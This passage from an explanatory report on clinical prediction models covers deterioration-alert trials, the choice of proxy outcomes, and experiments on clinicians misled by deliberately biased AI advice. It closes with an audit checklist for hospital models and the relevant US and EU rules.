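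*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 60,893 hospital stays. The risk of death was 35.6% lower on wards that used the system, while unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. The likely reason is that the system passed nurses' worries to doctors who didn't already know about them. But the trial compared the system with usual care, not with a version that lacked the nursing inputs, so it can't show that those inputs made the difference. The fall in mortality is also very large for an early warning score and needs replication.

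A heart failure trial found no benefit from showing doctors their patients' estimated risk of death within a year. In *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*, Ahmad, Desai and colleagues (2022) randomised 3,124 patients and showed doctors this estimate for about half of them. In that group, 38.9% died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% of the others. Doctors prescribed the recommended drugs about equally often in both groups.

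The target probably explains this result better than the inputs do. A patient's risk of dying under current care doesn't identify a treatment that would lower it. However, the trial can't show whether the target was unhelpful or the alert gave doctors nothing new to act on.

The outcome researchers choose for a study can itself be a proxy. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied 9,938 patients at one hospital without randomising them. The alert and the response to it were associated with a 10.4 percentage point lower risk (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. According to The Hospitalist, deaths did not fall, and the alert came with a new routine in which nurses and doctors worked together.

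Two of those three events are decisions by staff, so a new routine could reduce them without making anyone healthier. In the CONCERN trial, transfers to intensive care rose while deaths fell, so counting only transfers would have made the system look harmful.

*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* describes a trial of a mortality score that had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals. The trial counts how often doctors change a treatment plan after seeing the score, but this count doesn't show whether the new plan is better.

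Cost is becoming a weaker excuse for not running trials. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, describe a trial of a sepsis algorithm that has run in six hospitals since June 2024. Standard tools in the record software find eligible patients, randomise them and show the doctor an alert.

### Clinicians given flawed advice

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this safeguard with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each case, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

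Clinicians reviewed the first two cases without a model and six others with one. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist. A standard model made the predictions in three of the six cases, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them in the other three. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers also randomly assigned about half the clinicians to see heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that most affected each prediction.

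Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Advice shown | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

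Most of the loss in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have. The heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, which should have warned the clinicians. Yet adding heat maps improved accuracy with the biased model by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes both no effect and a recovery of more than half of the lost accuracy, so the experiment doesn't support relying on heat maps.

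This study is the most direct evidence that a shortcut in a model can lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens on a ward. The clinicians, whose median age was 34, answered an online survey and could not examine the patient or order another test.

Experience seems to help readers somewhat when AI suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

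Errors of this kind also occur when AI helps on average. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, AI generally improved diagnosis, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though it seemed to worsen the effect on performance.

One proposed solution is to have the model withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. Some clinicians saw the wrong predictions, while others saw a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the judgements for which the researchers' system flagged the model's prediction as potentially harmful. Nearly all of these predictions were wrong.

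| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have a disease when the model showed no prediction for it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those, so it would show some wrong predictions.

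The share of treatments missed rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among the others. Those with prior experience were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

Some evidence on explanations is more favourable. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

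Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice offer little support for their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors find errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. With a ranked list of possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. The step-by-step format may have helped mainly by persuading doctors to accept correct advice, and its diagnoses were also correct slightly more often (80% versus 75%).

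Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the light could be green for a wrong answer if the other models had all learned the same mistake from similar data.

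### Auditing a model

Clinicians often miss a model's flaws, so hospitals need to look for them before using it. Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 11 questions, starting with the label and ending with how staff use the output. For example, a hospital could work through the checklist before using a readmission model to decide which patients get a nurse's visit after discharge.

The auditors first write down the construct, before reading the developer's accuracy figures. Here it might be harm in the next month that a visit could prevent, while the label is an unplanned return within 30 days. Without analysing any data, the auditors can see that the label leaves out deaths at home and includes returns that no visit would have prevented.

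Next, the auditors measure the gap by group. Clinicians who can't see the scores review the charts of patients with similar scores and phone some of them to find needs the charts don't record. The auditors then compare how many patients in each group needed help. With 150 patients per group, the estimated difference could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction, so a review of this size will find only large gaps.

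In the third step, the auditors ask what had to happen for each input value to enter the record. Wang and colleagues cite a stroke model whose predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with stroke but are more common in the records of people who use a lot of healthcare. The auditors can retrain the model without such inputs, then compare the versions on the reviewed patients.

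The hospital then runs the model silently on its own patients. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial of an overdose model that ran silently for four months before it was used. Auditors should count only predictions made early enough to change care, and check calibration in each group near the threshold for action. Good results elsewhere aren't enough. Wang and colleagues mention a kidney injury model that performed excellently where it was built but worse at five other sites.

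After launch, the hospital tracks patients' outcomes and staff decisions as well as accuracy. If fewer patients return than the model predicted, the model may be miscalibrated or the visits may be working. Introducing the visits on randomly chosen wards first would help distinguish the two.

Staff may also treat the same score differently depending on the patient, which an audit of the scores alone would miss. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with written cases in which showing judges a risk score lowered the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for relatively poor defendants from 45.8% to 61.2%.

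The checklist can identify where harm might arise but cannot measure how much there is. Wang and colleagues applied it to four readmission models using published studies and documentation, without patient records that could have confirmed their concerns.

### What the law requires

US and EU law require parts of such an audit. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying the ban to tools that support clinical decisions, from neural networks to paper flowcharts. The rule did not forbid race adjustment, but from May 2025 it required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They also had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the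 risk of discrimination from using those tools.

This search starts with the inputs, so it can easily miss a bad label. A hospital would have had to list the cost algorithm because it used age and sex, even though it did not use race. If the hospital then checked only how the algorithm used age and sex, it would not have found the racial gap. The general ban covers discrimination from any source, but the rule does not specifically require anyone to compare a label with what it stands for.

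A separate 2024 federal transparency rule comes closer to addressing the choice of prediction target. It requires developers of certified health record software to tell users about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's output, intended use, training data, demographic inputs, tests of validity and fairness, and any studies of patient outcomes. A hospital could learn from these disclosures that a model sold to find patients in need predicts cost. But the rule requires only disclosure, so a developer could comply while keeping cost as the label. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements. Without them, hospitals would have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts.

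The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Congress excluded software that gives clinicians recommendations whose basis they can independently review, provided the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals and meets certain other conditions. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA relaxed its reading of this exclusion. For example, it said it would not enforce device requirements for some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

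The exclusion concerns whether a clinician can check a recommendation, not whether the developer chose a suitable target or inputs. The 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues casts doubt on how much protection such checking gives. This evidence is indirect because the experiment involved a model that reads X-rays, which would still count as a device.

The European Union's AI Act deals most directly with the target. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Developers of high-risk systems must also record their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, state what the system is designed to optimise, and examine the data for bias. The first two of these three duties correspond to naming the construct and the label in an audit, and the third could uncover inputs that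 reflect the care patients received.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, documenting an assumption won't test it. If a developer records that cost represents health need, someone would still have to compare the two in patients.
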